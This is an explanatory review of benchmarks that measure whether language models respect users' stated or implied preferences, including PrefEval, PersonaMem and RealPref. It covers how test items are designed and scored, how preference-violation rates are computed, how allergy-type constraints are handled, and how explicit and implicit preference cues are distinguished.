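# Benchmarks for personalized preference following: building test items and scoring adherence

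## What a preference-following benchmark measures

A preference-following benchmark tests whether a large language model's answers respect a user's preferences. Each test conversation contains some sign of what the user likes, dislikes, requires or refuses, and ends with a request to which that preference is relevant. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who says "I don't like jazz" and later asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans. The city is known for jazz, so a typical guidebook answer would put jazz clubs near the top, but an answer that respects this user's preference would leave them out without comment.

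### The formal frame

Zhao and colleagues, whose benchmark is called PrefEval, write a conversation as a sequence of $m$ turns:

$$C = \{(u_1, b_1), (u_2, b_2), \ldots, (u_m, b_m)\}$$

Here $u_i$ is the user's $i$-th message and $b_i$ is the model's reply to it. At some point the user reveals a preference $p$, in a single sentence or over several exchanges. The user's last message, $u_m$, is the query $q$, and everything before it is the history. The benchmark grades the model's final reply, $b_m$. The basic test item is a preference-query pair $(p, q)$, such as "I don't like jazz" together with "What should I do in New Orleans?". Item writers choose $q$ so that a generic answer would probably go against $p$.

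Filler turns separate $p$ from $q$. Zhao and colleagues take theirs from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million real conversations between users and 25 language models. The filler consists of sessions, each on one topic, as if the user had closed the chat and come back another day. The experimenter can therefore keep the same pair and increase the distance between $p$ and $q$ from a few turns to several hundred.

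*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same notation for its benchmark, RealPref, but gives each synthetic user a whole set of preferences $P = \{p_1, \ldots, p_k\}$. A language model wrote each user's profile, preferences and conversations. Each user has thirteen preferences, ten of which have conversations written to express them. The other three have none, so the model being tested has to deduce them. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products may well want eco-friendly cleaning supplies too. A preference $p$ therefore need not appear in the history, as long as the history gives good grounds for it.

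An answer adheres to a preference when it respects the preference and still meets the request. It violates the preference when it recommends or does something the preference rules out. If a user who wants to avoid jazz asks what to do in New Orleans, a reply that declines to suggest anything respects the preference but doesn't meet the request, so Zhao and colleagues count it as an error. They do not check whether recommendations are accurate, so an answer can pass even if it sends the user to a cooking school that closed years ago.

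### Four abilities

Zhao and colleagues name four abilities that a model needs in order to score well on PrefEval. A model can lack any one of them and still have the other three.

*Preference inference* is working out from the dialogue what the user likes or refuses. "I don't like jazz" is an explicit preference and leaves little to infer. The preference is implicit if the user once asked for evening plans, was offered a jazz club, a comedy night and a pottery class, and answered "anything but the first". A model that treats this answer as a decision about one evening has failed at inference. When the New Orleans question arrives, the model may still have the old exchange in its context and may take into account every preference it has identified, but it has not identified the dislike of jazz.

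*Long-context retrieval* requires the model to find a preference stated much earlier in the conversation. A user may say clearly that they dislike jazz, but after three hundred turns about tax forms and Python errors, the model recommends jazz clubs as if the user had never said so. An experimenter can test whether distance caused the failure by moving the remark next to the query and checking whether the jazz clubs drop out of the answer.

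The third ability, *preference following*, shares its name with the whole task. Zhao and colleagues use the term here to mean giving a relevant answer that fits the preference, once the model has the preference available. In one failure of this kind, the reply opens with "Since you're not a jazz fan" and then suggests an evening at Preservation Hall, a jazz venue.

The last ability is *personalization proactiveness*, which means using the other three without being told to. A model that lacks only this ability answers the bare question with the guidebook list. If the query includes a sentence asking for an answer consistent with what the user said earlier, the model leaves out the jazz. Researchers call such a sentence a reminder, and a query without any hint or example zero-shot. The gap between the model's scores in the two conditions is a rough measure of how much information about the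 user it has but doesn't use unless reminded.

A single answer passes only if all four succeed, so a jazz club in the itinerary shows that at least one failed, but not which one. Zhao and colleagues look for the cause indirectly, by changing one condition at a time (the distance, the way the user expresses the preference, the presence of a reminder) and sorting the wrong answers into types. The list is a good account of what can go wrong, but PrefEval does not score the four separately.

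PrefEval also barely tests one part of the fourth ability, proactiveness. Zhao and colleagues define proactiveness as knowing *when* to personalize as well as how, yet they write every query so that the preference applies to it. A model that mentioned the user's dislike of jazz in every reply, including replies about tax forms, would lose little or no credit. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a group of tasks to test for this fault. They call it over-personalization, which means using a preference where it is irrelevant, unwelcome or inappropriate. One of their examples is an explanation of how language models work that begins with the user's taste in food.

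### Neighbouring tasks

Several older kinds of test look similar but measure something else. The closest kind tests recall of facts about the user. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 questions about details buried in long chat histories. In one, the user mentions listening to audiobooks on a 45-minute commute each way, and later asks "How long is my commute to work?" This question makes clear which fact is needed and has one right answer. The New Orleans query doesn't mention music, and many different itineraries would satisfy it. A model can therefore do well on the first kind of question but poorly on the second, because nothing in the second prompts it to look for the user's preference.

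Benchmarks for memory and for preference following overlap. One of the seven question types in LongMemEval, a memory benchmark, concerns preferences. In one example, a user who has asked about a flash for a Sony camera and about cleaning a Sony lens later wants accessories for "my photography setup", and a good answer suggests things that work with Sony equipment. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which presents the first version of the PersonaMem benchmark, also tests both. Some of its seven query types call for recommendations that fit the user's current preferences, while others call for a fact the user once shared or the reason their taste changed. The overall score therefore blends memory with preference following, and the scores by query type are more informative about preference following alone.

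Preference following also differs from instruction following. In "Plan three days in New Orleans, no jazz", the constraint comes with the request. "I don't like jazz" only reports a taste, which the model has to turn into a constraint on a later request. Guo and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks, including PrefEval, still resemble instruction following because each conversation centers on a single preference without simulating the person who holds it. The criticism has some merit, since PrefEval fills its histories with strangers' chats and includes only one sentence or one short dialogue from the user. But RealPref only partly fixes the problem. It has 2,000 or 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of material about each user, and reaches longer histories only by adding random conversations that contain no personal information.

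In imitation tasks, the model has to produce what the user would have produced. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), an early personalization benchmark, defines a user's profile as a set of past inputs paired with the outputs that the user wrote or approved. The model uses that profile to write the headline a particular journalist would put on an article, paraphrase a tweet in its author's style, or pick which of fifteen tags a particular person would attach to a film. Not all seven LaMP tasks concern style; in one, the model predicts which of two papers a researcher will cite. All seven have an answer key, because the user actually wrote the headline or cited the paper. LaMP scores labels by how closely they match the user's, and texts by ROUGE, which measures how much wording two texts share. The traveller in New Orleans has written no itinerary to compare with, so a preference-following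 benchmark has to check the model's answer against a constraint that many answers could satisfy.

A preference can be about style, as when a user wants short replies. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates behavioural preferences (tone, ways of reasoning and communicating) from topical ones (interests, likes and dislikes). Zhao and colleagues place PrefEval on the topical side, with what they call lifestyle preferences about food, travel, shopping and entertainment. A good PrefEval score is weak evidence that a model will keep its replies short for someone who asked for that last month.

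Finally, role-play tests give the model a character and measure whether it stays in that character. The word "persona" can mean either the character the model plays or the description of the user it serves. Xu and colleagues distinguish modelling the user from defining the agent's own role. In the PersonaMem series, "persona" refers to the user, but PersonaMem-v3 also includes chats with a companion character that the AI plays, and some of its tasks require a post or reply in the user's own voice. Its total score covers much more than adherence to preferences.

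### The main benchmarks

Researchers put the query to a model in two ways. In a generation task, the model writes a free-text answer, as it would for a real user. An LLM judge, a second language model, usually grades the answer against written criteria, called a rubric, and returns a verdict or a score. In a classification task, the model chooses among existing answers. A multiple-choice item presents the query with several options, usually four, one of which suits this user, and a program counts how often the model picks it. RealPref also has true-or-false items, in which the model judges whether a single option is suitable. Some researchers add a blind test, which uses the same items without the history, to find out how many a model can answer without knowing anything about the user.

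The length of a history matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Developers measure this limit, called the context window, in tokens. In PrefEval, ten turns of conversation come to about 3,000 tokens and three hundred turns to about 103,000.

The table below lists the five benchmarks that matter most here. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the second in its series, is the only one not yet introduced. It focuses on preferences that users reveal in passing while asking for something else, such as help with an email.

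| Benchmark | Date | Built by | Test material | Length of history in tokens | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval | February 2025 | Zhao and colleagues | 3,000 preference-query pairs on 20 topics | up to 100,000 | free text; four options |
| PersonaMem (v1) | April 2025 | Jiang and colleagues | 20 users, over 180 histories, about 6,000 queries | about 32,000, 128,000 or 1 million | four options |
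| PersonaMem-v2 | December 2025 | Jiang and colleagues | 1,000 users, over 20,000 preferences, 5,000 test questions | 32,000 or 128,000 | free text; four options |
| RealPref | 2026 | Guo and colleagues | 100 users, 1,300 preference-query pairs | 2,000 to 247,000 | free text; four options; true or false |
| PersonaMem-v3 | August 2026 | Jiang and colleagues | 200 users, activity on six platforms | about 400,000 on average | free text; ranking of posts; tasks with tools |

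The benchmarks' sizes are not directly comparable, because PrefEval's 3,000 pairs are 1,000 different pairs, each with the preference expressed in three ways. The wrong options also differ. In PrefEval they conflict with the user's preference, while in the first PersonaMem they draw on outdated or irrelevant information about the user, so a model can answer incorrectly by relying on a preference the user no longer has.

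PersonaMem-v3 differs most from the jazz case. It builds its users from more than one million anonymized records of social media activity, mostly implicit signals such as watching a video to the end or scrolling past it. A language model then fills in the rest of each user's life. In the core ranking task, the tested model orders sixteen candidate posts, including a target post that the user engaged with shortly afterwards. The score, NDCG@5, is higher when the model places the target nearer the top of its first five. As in LaMP, the ranking is scored against what the user did next, without a judge deciding whether it respects a preference. However, people also click on things they would not say they like.

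## Writing a question that a generic answer gets wrong

A test item is informative only if an answer written without knowledge of the preference would probably violate it. If a user who dislikes jazz asks for a good dentist in New Orleans, any sensible answer respects the preference, so a model that has forgotten it scores as well as one that remembers it. Zhao and colleagues wrote PrefEval's queries with this in mind, and Guo and colleagues adopted the same rule for RealPref.

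### Two violation rates

The rule amounts to a difference between two rates. Take a pair $(p, q)$ and count only answers that meet the request. Let $v_0$ be the share of those answers that violate $p$ when the model sees the query alone, and $v_1$ the share when the model sees the preference right beside the query. The item separates models that use the preference from models that ignore it to the extent that

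$$d(p, q) = v_0 - v_1$$

is large. Suppose a researcher collects twenty answers in each condition for three queries, all paired with "I don't like jazz". The numbers here are invented.

| Query | $v_0$ | $v_1$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should I do in New Orleans? | 18/20 = 0.90 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Where in New Orleans can I spend an evening away from the music? | 1/20 = 0.05 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0 |
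| Which New Orleans jazz club should I book for Friday? | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 0 |

The evening query leaks enough of the preference that a model can respect it by accident. The jazz-club query is impossible because every answer that meets the request breaks the preference. Both queries have a difference of zero, so a researcher needs to see the two rates separately to know what went wrong.

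Bad items also narrow the score gap between models that use preferences and models that ignore them. In a test of 100 good items like the opening query, a model that ignores preferences would pass about 10 and a model that always uses them about 95. If 20 of the 100 items were leaking and another 20 were impossible, the first model would pass about 25 and the second about 76.

*PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark of personalized reasoning, already has both conditions. In its baseline condition, models receive a problem with no information about the person asking. In its oracle condition, they also receive the person's full preference profile. These runs are meant to score models, but they could also be used to check each item.

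*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models, which score answers by how good people would find them, on pairs of answers where one suits a particular user better. Without the user's profile, reward models still picked the right answer 70 to 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, because many things that individual users wanted, such as a clear structure or practical advice, are things most people want. The paper defends this overlap as a feature of realistic preferences, which is fair, since people often do want what a good generic answer would give them. But such an item barely tests whether a model can use the profile, so a benchmark that keeps these items should publish the scores with and without the profile side by side.

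### How PrefEval's items were made

Zhao and colleagues started with 20 topics on which people often ask chatbots for advice. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote about 10,000 preference-query pairs, each with a short explanation of why the query is hard to answer without going against the preference. One pair combines a severe gluten intolerance with a request for must-try restaurants in Rome. Another combines "I always avoid wearing floral patterns" with a request for fashionable spring dresses.

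People and language models then filtered the pairs in several stages. Labellers discarded impossible items like the jazz-club booking, where the query directly contradicted the preference. They also discarded leaking items, where the query already agreed with the preference and left the model nothing extra to consider, and items where the query left out something essential, such as a location.

To estimate $v_0$, the researchers sampled responses from five language models that had not seen the preferences, and gave priority to pairs with higher violation rates. They also wrote a prompt that had a language model rate each pair, using 50 examples labelled by people as a guide. It rated how easily an uninformed answer would violate the preference (high, medium or low) and whether a model that knows the preference still has to reason in order to follow it (high or low). About 3,000 pairs survived.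 From these the researchers chose about 50 per topic by hand, which left 1,000. (The survivors are not the finished benchmark's 3,000 items, which all come from the final 1,000 pairs.)

This procedure measures $v_0$ but not $v_1$, so it can't separate good items from impossible ones. Both have a high $v_0$, and selecting for high violation rates lets in both. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark about architecture, had the same problem. Four models screened its 2,200 candidate questions, and all four got the same 147 wrong. Such questions might be difficult, ambiguous or invalid, so people had to review them. In PrefEval, this review consists of the labellers' validity checks and the final selection by hand.

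The questions seem well written, at least for restaurants, where the published results allow a rough check. With ten turns between preference and query, Gemini 1.5 Pro failed 93% of the restaurant items with the bare query and 9% with a reminder. OpenAI's o1-preview failed only 2% with a reminder. If Gemini's bare-query answers were about as bad as answers from a model that had never seen the preference, the difference $d$ for this topic is around 0.84. This figure is approximate because failures here include unhelpful answers as well as violations. Still, a difference this large implies that few items are impossible and not many leak.

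### What a query may give away

A query can leak the preference by stating it or the motive behind it. Guo and colleagues give an example of each. In one, the user prefers companies with unlimited sick days, and the bad query is "Which companies have the most generous sick leave policies?" A model with no information about the user would answer it well. In the good version, the user is moving to Seattle, is looking for work, and asks for a suitable company.

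In another example, the user prefers traditional accommodation to modern hotels for the sake of cultural authenticity. In the bad query, the user wants to be fully immersed in the local culture and asks where to stay. This doesn't mention hotels, but the motive is enough to lead a model to suggest traditional inns. In the good query, the user says only that they are going to Japan and need accommodation. The prompt that generates RealPref's queries therefore calls for a single sentence in the user's voice, with no hint of the purpose behind it.

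The less information a query contains, the greater the risk that a failure is due to vagueness and not to the preference. The Seattle query, for example, doesn't mention an occupation, and PrefEval's labellers might well have discarded it for missing information. It is more defensible in RealPref, where the history includes conversations about the user's life and work, so a model that uses the history can find the occupation there. A model without the history has to guess the occupation or ask for it.

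The Japan query is weak for a different reason, because a generic answer about where to stay may well mention a ryokan, a traditional inn, alongside the hotels. Guo and colleagues told the model that wrote the queries to make violations likely, but they don't report how often free-text answers written without seeing the preferences violate them. They did run a blind test on the multiple-choice and true-or-false items. PrefEval's queries are better supported on this point, since five models were tested on them.

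A preference can also be too easy to guess. Someone who dislikes fast food will be happy with most chatbots' dietary advice, even if the chatbot doesn't know about the preference. Guo and colleagues therefore asked for preferences that common sense would not predict, including some mildly unhealthy or unconventional ones, such as enjoying fast food late at night or liking noisy places. But one sample preference in their paper, for herbal tea and fresh fruit over sugary sodas and packaged sweets, is close to what a chatbot would recommend to anybody.

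For PersonaMem-v2, Jiang and colleagues generated far more questions than they needed and kept about 30%. A question had to pass four filters:

- A chatbot must not be able to answer it correctly without the conversation history.
- The option marked as correct must reflect the user's true preference.
- No other option may reflect it.
- The text must be free of debris from generation, such as "Sure, here is the answer."

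Only the first filter concerns $v_0$. The others protect the answer key and stop formatting from revealing the answer. Each filter combines several votes from GPT-5, which also wrote the questions. So the first filter shows that GPT-5 could not guess the answer, but another model might.

Testing a question with the whole history removed also misses items that a model can answer from the user's background, because that background is removed too. With the history available, a model may infer a user's age, job or nationality without finding any evidence of the preference in question. If the preference fits the stereotype, the background is enough for a good guess. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy across the models they tested was 48.9% on stereotypical preferences, 41.6% on neutral ones and 33.0% on preferences that run against the stereotype. They attribute this pattern to reliance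 on what is typical of a population. A stricter check would keep the history and delete only the passages that reveal the preference.

### What counts as a violation

Both rates depend on what counts as a violation, which depends on the logical form of the preference. Guo and colleagues distinguish four forms. A relative preference ranks one thing above another. A negative preference rules something out and allows everything else. An exclusive preference accepts one thing and rejects everything else. A positive preference means liking something without disliking the alternatives. Their rubric scores alignment with the preference from 1 to 5, and the table below applies it to one example of each form.

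| Form | Example | Clear violation (score 1) | Partial fault | Respected (score 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | traditional inns over modern hotels | only modern hotels | both kinds (score 3) | traditional inns |
| Negative | no jazz | only jazz venues | a jazz venue among other things (score 2) | no jazz venue |
| Exclusive | electric cars only | only petrol cars | electric and petrol cars (score 2) | electric cars |
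| Positive | enjoys street food | none listed | only other kinds of food (score 3) | mostly street food |

In RealPref, an alignment score of 5 also requires suggestions and explanations tailored to the preference throughout. PrefEval's judge instead decides yes or no on whether the answer violates the preference. One recommendation that contradicts the preference counts as a violation, unless the answer acknowledges the preference and explains the choice or says how to avoid the conflict. An itinerary with nine good suggestions and one unexplained jazz club therefore violates the preference in PrefEval and scores 2 out of 5 for alignment in RealPref.

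The form of the preference also determines how $v_0$ changes with the length of an answer. Suppose each suggestion in an uninformed answer conflicts with the preference with probability $r$, independently of the others. For a negative preference, one bad suggestion among $n$ is enough, so under PrefEval's rule

$$v_0 = 1 - (1 - r)^n$$

If each suggestion has a probability $r = 0.2$ of violating a negative preference, an answer with one suggestion violates it 20% of the time, an answer with five 67%, and an answer with ten 89%. An answer clearly violates a relative preference only if every suggestion goes against it, so the violation rate for $n$ suggestions is $v_0 = r^n$. If 80% of the places a model suggests are modern hotels, the rate falls from 80% with one suggestion to 33% with five and 11% with ten. Suggestions in a real answer are not independent, but longer lists should still raise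 the violation rate for negative preferences and lower it for relative ones. A model that writes long lists will therefore violate more negative preferences than one that writes short lists, even if both ignore the user equally.

Positive preferences can hardly meet the design rule. A dinner recommendation that ignores a user's love of street food is a missed opportunity, but not a clear violation under the rubric. This may be why the examples in the PrefEval paper are full of words like "avoid", "refuse" and "phobia". A benchmark built on the rule mainly measures whether a model avoids what the user doesn't want, and gives much less evidence about whether it finds things the user would love.

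Mistaking one form of preference for another produces wrong grades. A user who says "I prefer electric cars" might accept a good hybrid, but one who says "I refuse to drive any vehicle that isn't electric", as in PrefEval, would not. If the item writer treats the first statement as a refusal, the judge will fail answers the user would have accepted, and the opposite mistake lets bad answers through. *Neither Over- nor Under-Constrained* (2026) addresses this by auditing the constraints used for grading. A language model first turns the user's history and a reference answer into a list of constraints, such as things the answer must provide or avoid. The audit then checks and improves the list for necessity and sufficiency before grading, because unnecessary constraints cause false rejections and an insufficient set causes false acceptances.

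### Tastes and safety constraints

In one PrefEval item, a user with a severe peanut allergy asks for authentic Thai restaurants to try on a trip to Thailand. The item satisfies the design rule because peanuts are common in Thai cooking, just as floral patterns are common in the spring dresses example. The benchmark's accuracy score counts the two items equally, even though ignoring the allergy could put the user in hospital, while a wrong dress recommendation would only be mildly annoying.

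PrefEval's definition of a violation works better for tastes than for allergies. An answer may include an option that could conflict with the preference as long as it acknowledges the preference and says how to avoid the conflict. For a traveller with a peanut allergy, that could mean a list of ordinary restaurants plus advice to tell the waiter. Some doctors would accept that advice and others would want much more, but the judge passes it either way. An answer that never mentions the allergy can also pass if nothing in it visibly contains peanuts. Satisfying a preference by luck does no harm when the preference is a taste, but a user with an allergy needs to know that the model took it into account.

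General safety tests don't fill this gap. *SafeCRS* (2026), a paper on conversational recommender systems, argues that existing safety methods define harm for the whole population and block the same content for everyone. But whether a horror film or a non-halal dish is appropriate depends on the person's age, culture or history of trauma. Thai noodles with peanuts are a harmless recommendation for most people, so a test for generally harmful content wouldn't be expected to flag them.

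A single score is not good enough for deciding whether to deploy an assistant. Two models that each pass 90 of 100 items get the same score, even if one fails ten items about clothes and the other fails ten about allergies. A single score may be good enough for research on memory, because remembering an allergy and remembering a dislike of floral patterns draw on the same abilities, and pooling all the items makes the estimate of those abilities more precise.

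PersonaMem-v3 only partly separates harmful mistakes from lesser ones. Jiang and colleagues give graded scores for qualities such as using relevant preferences and matching the user's voice, and treat certain faults as hard failures, including revealing private information and relying on outdated memories. But raising a topic the user recently disliked or rejected is also a hard failure. That could cover both suggesting a jazz club to someone who dislikes jazz and suggesting a peanut sauce to someone with a peanut allergy, so the division doesn't track how much harm a mistake would do.

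A separate score for safety constraints would need many more items than benchmarks usually devote to them. If a model passes all of 30 allergy items, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. To lower that bound to 1%, it would have to pass all of about 300 items. The design rule is also less suitable for safety constraints, because it discards queries where an uninformed answer is dangerous only 2% of the time. These queries barely distinguish one model from another, but a 2% rate would produce many dangerous answers if millions of people asked them.

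### What a low score means

Since the rule selects queries on which generic answers fail, a low score is not the share of everyday answers that violate a preference. Suppose one request in twenty is of the PrefEval kind, and a model fails 93% of those and 1% of the rest. Its overall violation rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.93 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.056$$

or a little under 6%, although it scores 7% on the benchmark. The one-in-twenty figure is made up, and nobody can replace it with a real one without a sample of ordinary requests from users whose preferences are known.

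*M-GATE* (2026), which tests whether models can detect grammatical errors in 30 languages, shows how large this effect can be. Its items had each fooled at least two of five models during collection, and several models scored near chance on them. On 541 ordinary items not selected for difficulty, the same models had correlations between 0.68 and 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. PrefEval would benefit from a similar comparison set of pairs that passed the validity checks but were not chosen for their high violation rates.

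A question set selected for difficulty can still rank models sensibly, even when its absolute scores are too low to describe everyday use. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which tests knowledge about Taiwan, used six models to select hard questions and then tested a seventh, repeating this for each of the seven. Selection lowered scores by 8 to 16%. When left out of the selection, mid-ranked models scored about where the rest of the pool would predict, and stronger models rose above the pool.

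A harder problem is that newer models may give different generic answers. PrefEval's $v_0$ describes the models of 2024, but researchers are still using its items. In August 2026, *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* tested memory methods on 1,000 explicit and 1,000 implicit PrefEval items. If newer models ask more questions before recommending anything, suggest fewer obvious places, or routinely warn about allergens, uninformed models will pass some items they would once have failed.

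A question that passes a filter based on one model may still be guessable by another. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered legal multiple-choice questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 20.4% of the remaining items right with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5% of the same items right under the same condition. PersonaMem-v2 is the closest parallel, although its filter hid the history rather than the question, because GPT-5 alone decided which questions a model could answer without it. PrefEval used five models and has free-text queries with no options to exploit, so it should be less vulnerable, but nobody has shown that it is immune.

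A rising score on old items can therefore mean that models have become better at using preferences, or that their uninformed answers have become less likely to violate them. In PrefEval's restaurant results, ten turns after the preference and without a reminder, o1-preview scored 50%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 7%. Better use of the preference is the more likely explanation, but the scores alone don't rule out the other. Evaluators can check with little extra work by giving each new model the same queries without the preferences and publishing that violation rate beside its score.

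## Stated and unstated preferences

A good test query can't be answered well without knowing the user's preference, so whether a model can succeed depends on how clearly the user revealed it. A user who says "I don't like jazz" has stated the preference outright, while one who turns down a jazz club one evening may have another reason. Researchers usually divide preferences into explicit and implicit ones, but there are many degrees in between, and each benchmark covers a different part of that range.

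### From plain statements to passing cues

Zhao and colleagues express each PrefEval preference in three ways. In the explicit form, the user states the preference in one sentence. For example, the user says "I have a phobia of birds" and later asks for a good pet for an apartment.

In the choice-based form, the user asks for a recommendation, the assistant offers several options, and the user accepts or rejects some of them. In one dialogue, the user doesn't enjoy pixel art in video games. The assistant suggests four games, three of them with pixel graphics. The user picks the fourth, Horizon Zero Dawn, and says the others "don't quite appeal to me".

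In the persona-driven form, the preference comes up during a four-to-eight-turn conversation about something else. In one example, a school librarian planning a reading event and a bookstore trip mentions needing gluten-free snacks.

Zhao and colleagues derived both implicit forms from the explicit sentence and kept the query the same. Any difference in score between forms therefore comes from how the user revealed the preference, not from the request. But whoever writes the dialogue already knows the preference, so a conversation that seems clear to them may look ambiguous to a reader who doesn't know it.

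Guo and colleagues illustrate RealPref's four forms with one user, who finds gym routines monotonous and prefers spontaneous activities such as dancing at community events.

| Form | How the user reveals the preference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | plainly, in one message | asks for ways to keep fit and says that gym routines are boring |
| 2. Mention in context | plainly, but partway through a longer conversation | asks for cheap weekend ideas, then mentions never having enjoyed gym routines |
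| 3. Stylistic hint | through contrast, metaphor, rhetorical questions or emotion, without words like "prefer" | can't understand "how people drag themselves onto a treadmill" |
| 4. Experience over sessions | in fragments, over two or three separate sessions | wants to start a gym routine, then reports in a later session that joining a flash mob was more fun |

The prompt that generates form 4 requires that the assistant be unable to infer the preference from any single session. The published example barely meets this requirement. In the first session, the user complains of "zoning out" on the treadmill, and in the second, the user calls the flash mob more fun than any gym session. An attentive reader could get a fair idea of the preference from either remark.

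The cues in PersonaMem-v2 are less direct still. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the user asks the chatbot to polish an email that reveals what kind of food they like. Other cues appear in messages to translate, social media posts and photos. The user isn't trying to tell the chatbot about themselves, so the model has to notice the preference while doing the task.

Here the model must also work out whose preference it is, a problem the other forms mostly avoid. If a user pastes in a colleague's email about a favorite steakhouse, the preference is the colleague's. PersonaMem-v2 includes messages written by other people to test whether models distinguish those people's preferences from the user's.

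### Noticing and inferring

In a PrefEval conversation about children's books, a librarian asks about places to "grab a gluten-free snack due to my severe intolerance". The model has to notice this remark and use it when the user later asks where to eat. This is a useful test, but "implicit" is a misleading name for it because the model doesn't have to infer the intolerance.

Guo and colleagues make the same criticism. They compare PrefEval's persona-driven form to their own form 2, which they class as explicit, and they describe the choice-based form as a straightforward statement of which option the user prefers and why. That description fits some dialogues, such as one where the user picks an Italian restaurant because the others seem "a bit too spicy" and another where the user wants to avoid anything with peanuts. In the Horizon Zero Dawn dialogue, however, the user gives no reason.

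RealPref's form 3 is open to a similar objection. It bars the user from saying "like", "prefer" or "dislike", but the user in the gym example would "rather" dance than count reps in front of a mirror. That still states a preference, so a model that understands ordinary English may have little to infer.

Rewriting a preference can also change what it means. The librarian's explicit preference is to avoid restaurants that serve food containing gluten, but the remark in the dialogue implies only that the librarian needs gluten-free options. A restaurant with bread on the tables and a good gluten-free menu would satisfy the remark but not the explicit preference. Similarly, the user who would "rather avoid" peanuts in the choice dialogue has a peanut allergy in the explicit version. If the judge grades against the explicit preference, a model can lose credit for a response that fits what the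 user said in the dialogue.

### When the evidence fits several preferences

The user's choice of Horizon Zero Dawn has several possible explanations. The three rejected games, Undertale, Stardew Valley and Celeste, are small independent productions with pixel art, while Horizon is a big-budget game with an open world. The user may dislike pixel art, want an open world, or prefer expensive productions. Or the user may have no lasting preference and just have wanted Horizon that day. The assistant's descriptions give slight support to the pixel art explanation, since they mention pixel art for each of the rejected games, but they also mention Horizon's open world.

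Bayes' rule shows what evidence would settle the matter. Let $e$ be what the user said or did, $p$ the preference the item writer had in mind, and $p'$ a rival explanation. Then

$$\frac{P(p \mid e)}{P(p' \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid p)}{P(e \mid p')} \times \frac{P(p)}{P(p')}$$

The last fraction gives the odds before the user chose anything. The fraction before it measures how much better $p$ explains the choice than $p'$ does. Suppose nine in ten people who dislike pixel art would pick Horizon from that list, and so would nine in ten people who want a big-budget game. That fraction is then 1, so the choice doesn't change the odds between the two explanations.

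A different choice could distinguish people who dislike pixel art from fans of big-budget games. Suppose the assistant offers two small-studio games, Celeste, which has pixel art, and Hollow Knight, which has hand-drawn art. If nine in ten people who dislike pixel art choose Hollow Knight, while fans of big-budget games split evenly, then choosing Hollow Knight multiplies the odds that the user dislikes pixel art, rather than being a fan of big-budget games, by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Five independent choices of this kind would turn even odds into about 19 to 1.

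In an implicit item, what the user says or does must therefore be much more likely if they hold the target preference than if they hold any plausible alternative. Otherwise a model has little evidence beyond what most people like, which would help explain why Jiang and colleagues found higher accuracy on stereotypical preferences.

Ambiguous evidence makes scores inaccurate, because a model can pass after a wrong inference or fail after a reasonable one. A model that wrongly concludes the user wants big-budget games will suggest another one, which probably has no pixel art, so it passes. A model that reasonably concludes the user wants an open world might suggest Terraria and fail, because Terraria has an open world but is drawn in pixel art.

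Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a choice among options doesn't guarantee a correct inference. They argue that the errors are acceptable because the strongest method scores around 90% when the query comes soon after the dialogue. That score puts a rough upper limit on the number of impossible items, since a model can't often pass those, but it doesn't show that the model identified the right preference in the items it passed.

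RealPref has a more direct check, the Easy Test. Guo and colleagues showed people only the conversation that expresses a preference, followed by the matching multiple-choice question. On a sample of 100 items each from forms 3 and 4, people answered 98% and 96% correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite took the same test on all the items in these two forms and scored 97% and 96%.

These results show that the conversations contain enough information to pick the right option out of four. Choosing an option is easier than working out the preference unaided, because the options narrow down what it could be. The same Gemini model got 56% of RealPref's multiple-choice questions right without the conversation. Its true-or-false results are better evidence, since it scored 97% and 95% with the conversation but only 55% without it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

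A stricter test would have several people read the conversation and write down the preference in their own words. If one reader writes "no pixel art" and another "likes open worlds", the item needs more evidence. The readers should also come from outside the project, unlike RealPref's human annotators, who were graduate students who had contributed to RealPref.

### How scores change with the form

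When the query came ten turns after the preference, without a reminder or retrieval, the six models that Zhao and colleagues compared scored between 6% and 17% on every form. Such low scores leave little room for differences between the forms, so the researchers compared them with a reminder added to the query. The table also includes their results with retrieval, in which a search program finds the five earlier exchanges most similar to the query and adds them to the prompt. All figures are percentages of free-text answers that passed, averaged over 20 topics.

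| Model | Reminder: explicit | Reminder: choice | Reminder: persona | Retrieval: explicit | Retrieval: choice | Retrieval: persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99 | 91 | 93 | 92 | 91 | 80 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 92 | 80 | 61 | 85 | 79 | 51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85 | 67 | 57 | 88 | 85 | 76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 | 50 | 21 | 85 | 76 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 90 | 69 | 72 | 91 | 77 | 72 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 93 | 76 | 85 | 91 | 75 | 73 |

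With a reminder, five of the six models do best on explicit preferences, but which implicit form is harder varies by model. Zhao and colleagues write that the Claude and Llama models do worse on the persona dialogues and the Mistral models on the choices. Claude 3 Sonnet is an exception here, with 93% on the persona dialogues and 91% on the choices. After 70 turns it fits their description, with 66% on the persona dialogues and 77% on the choices.

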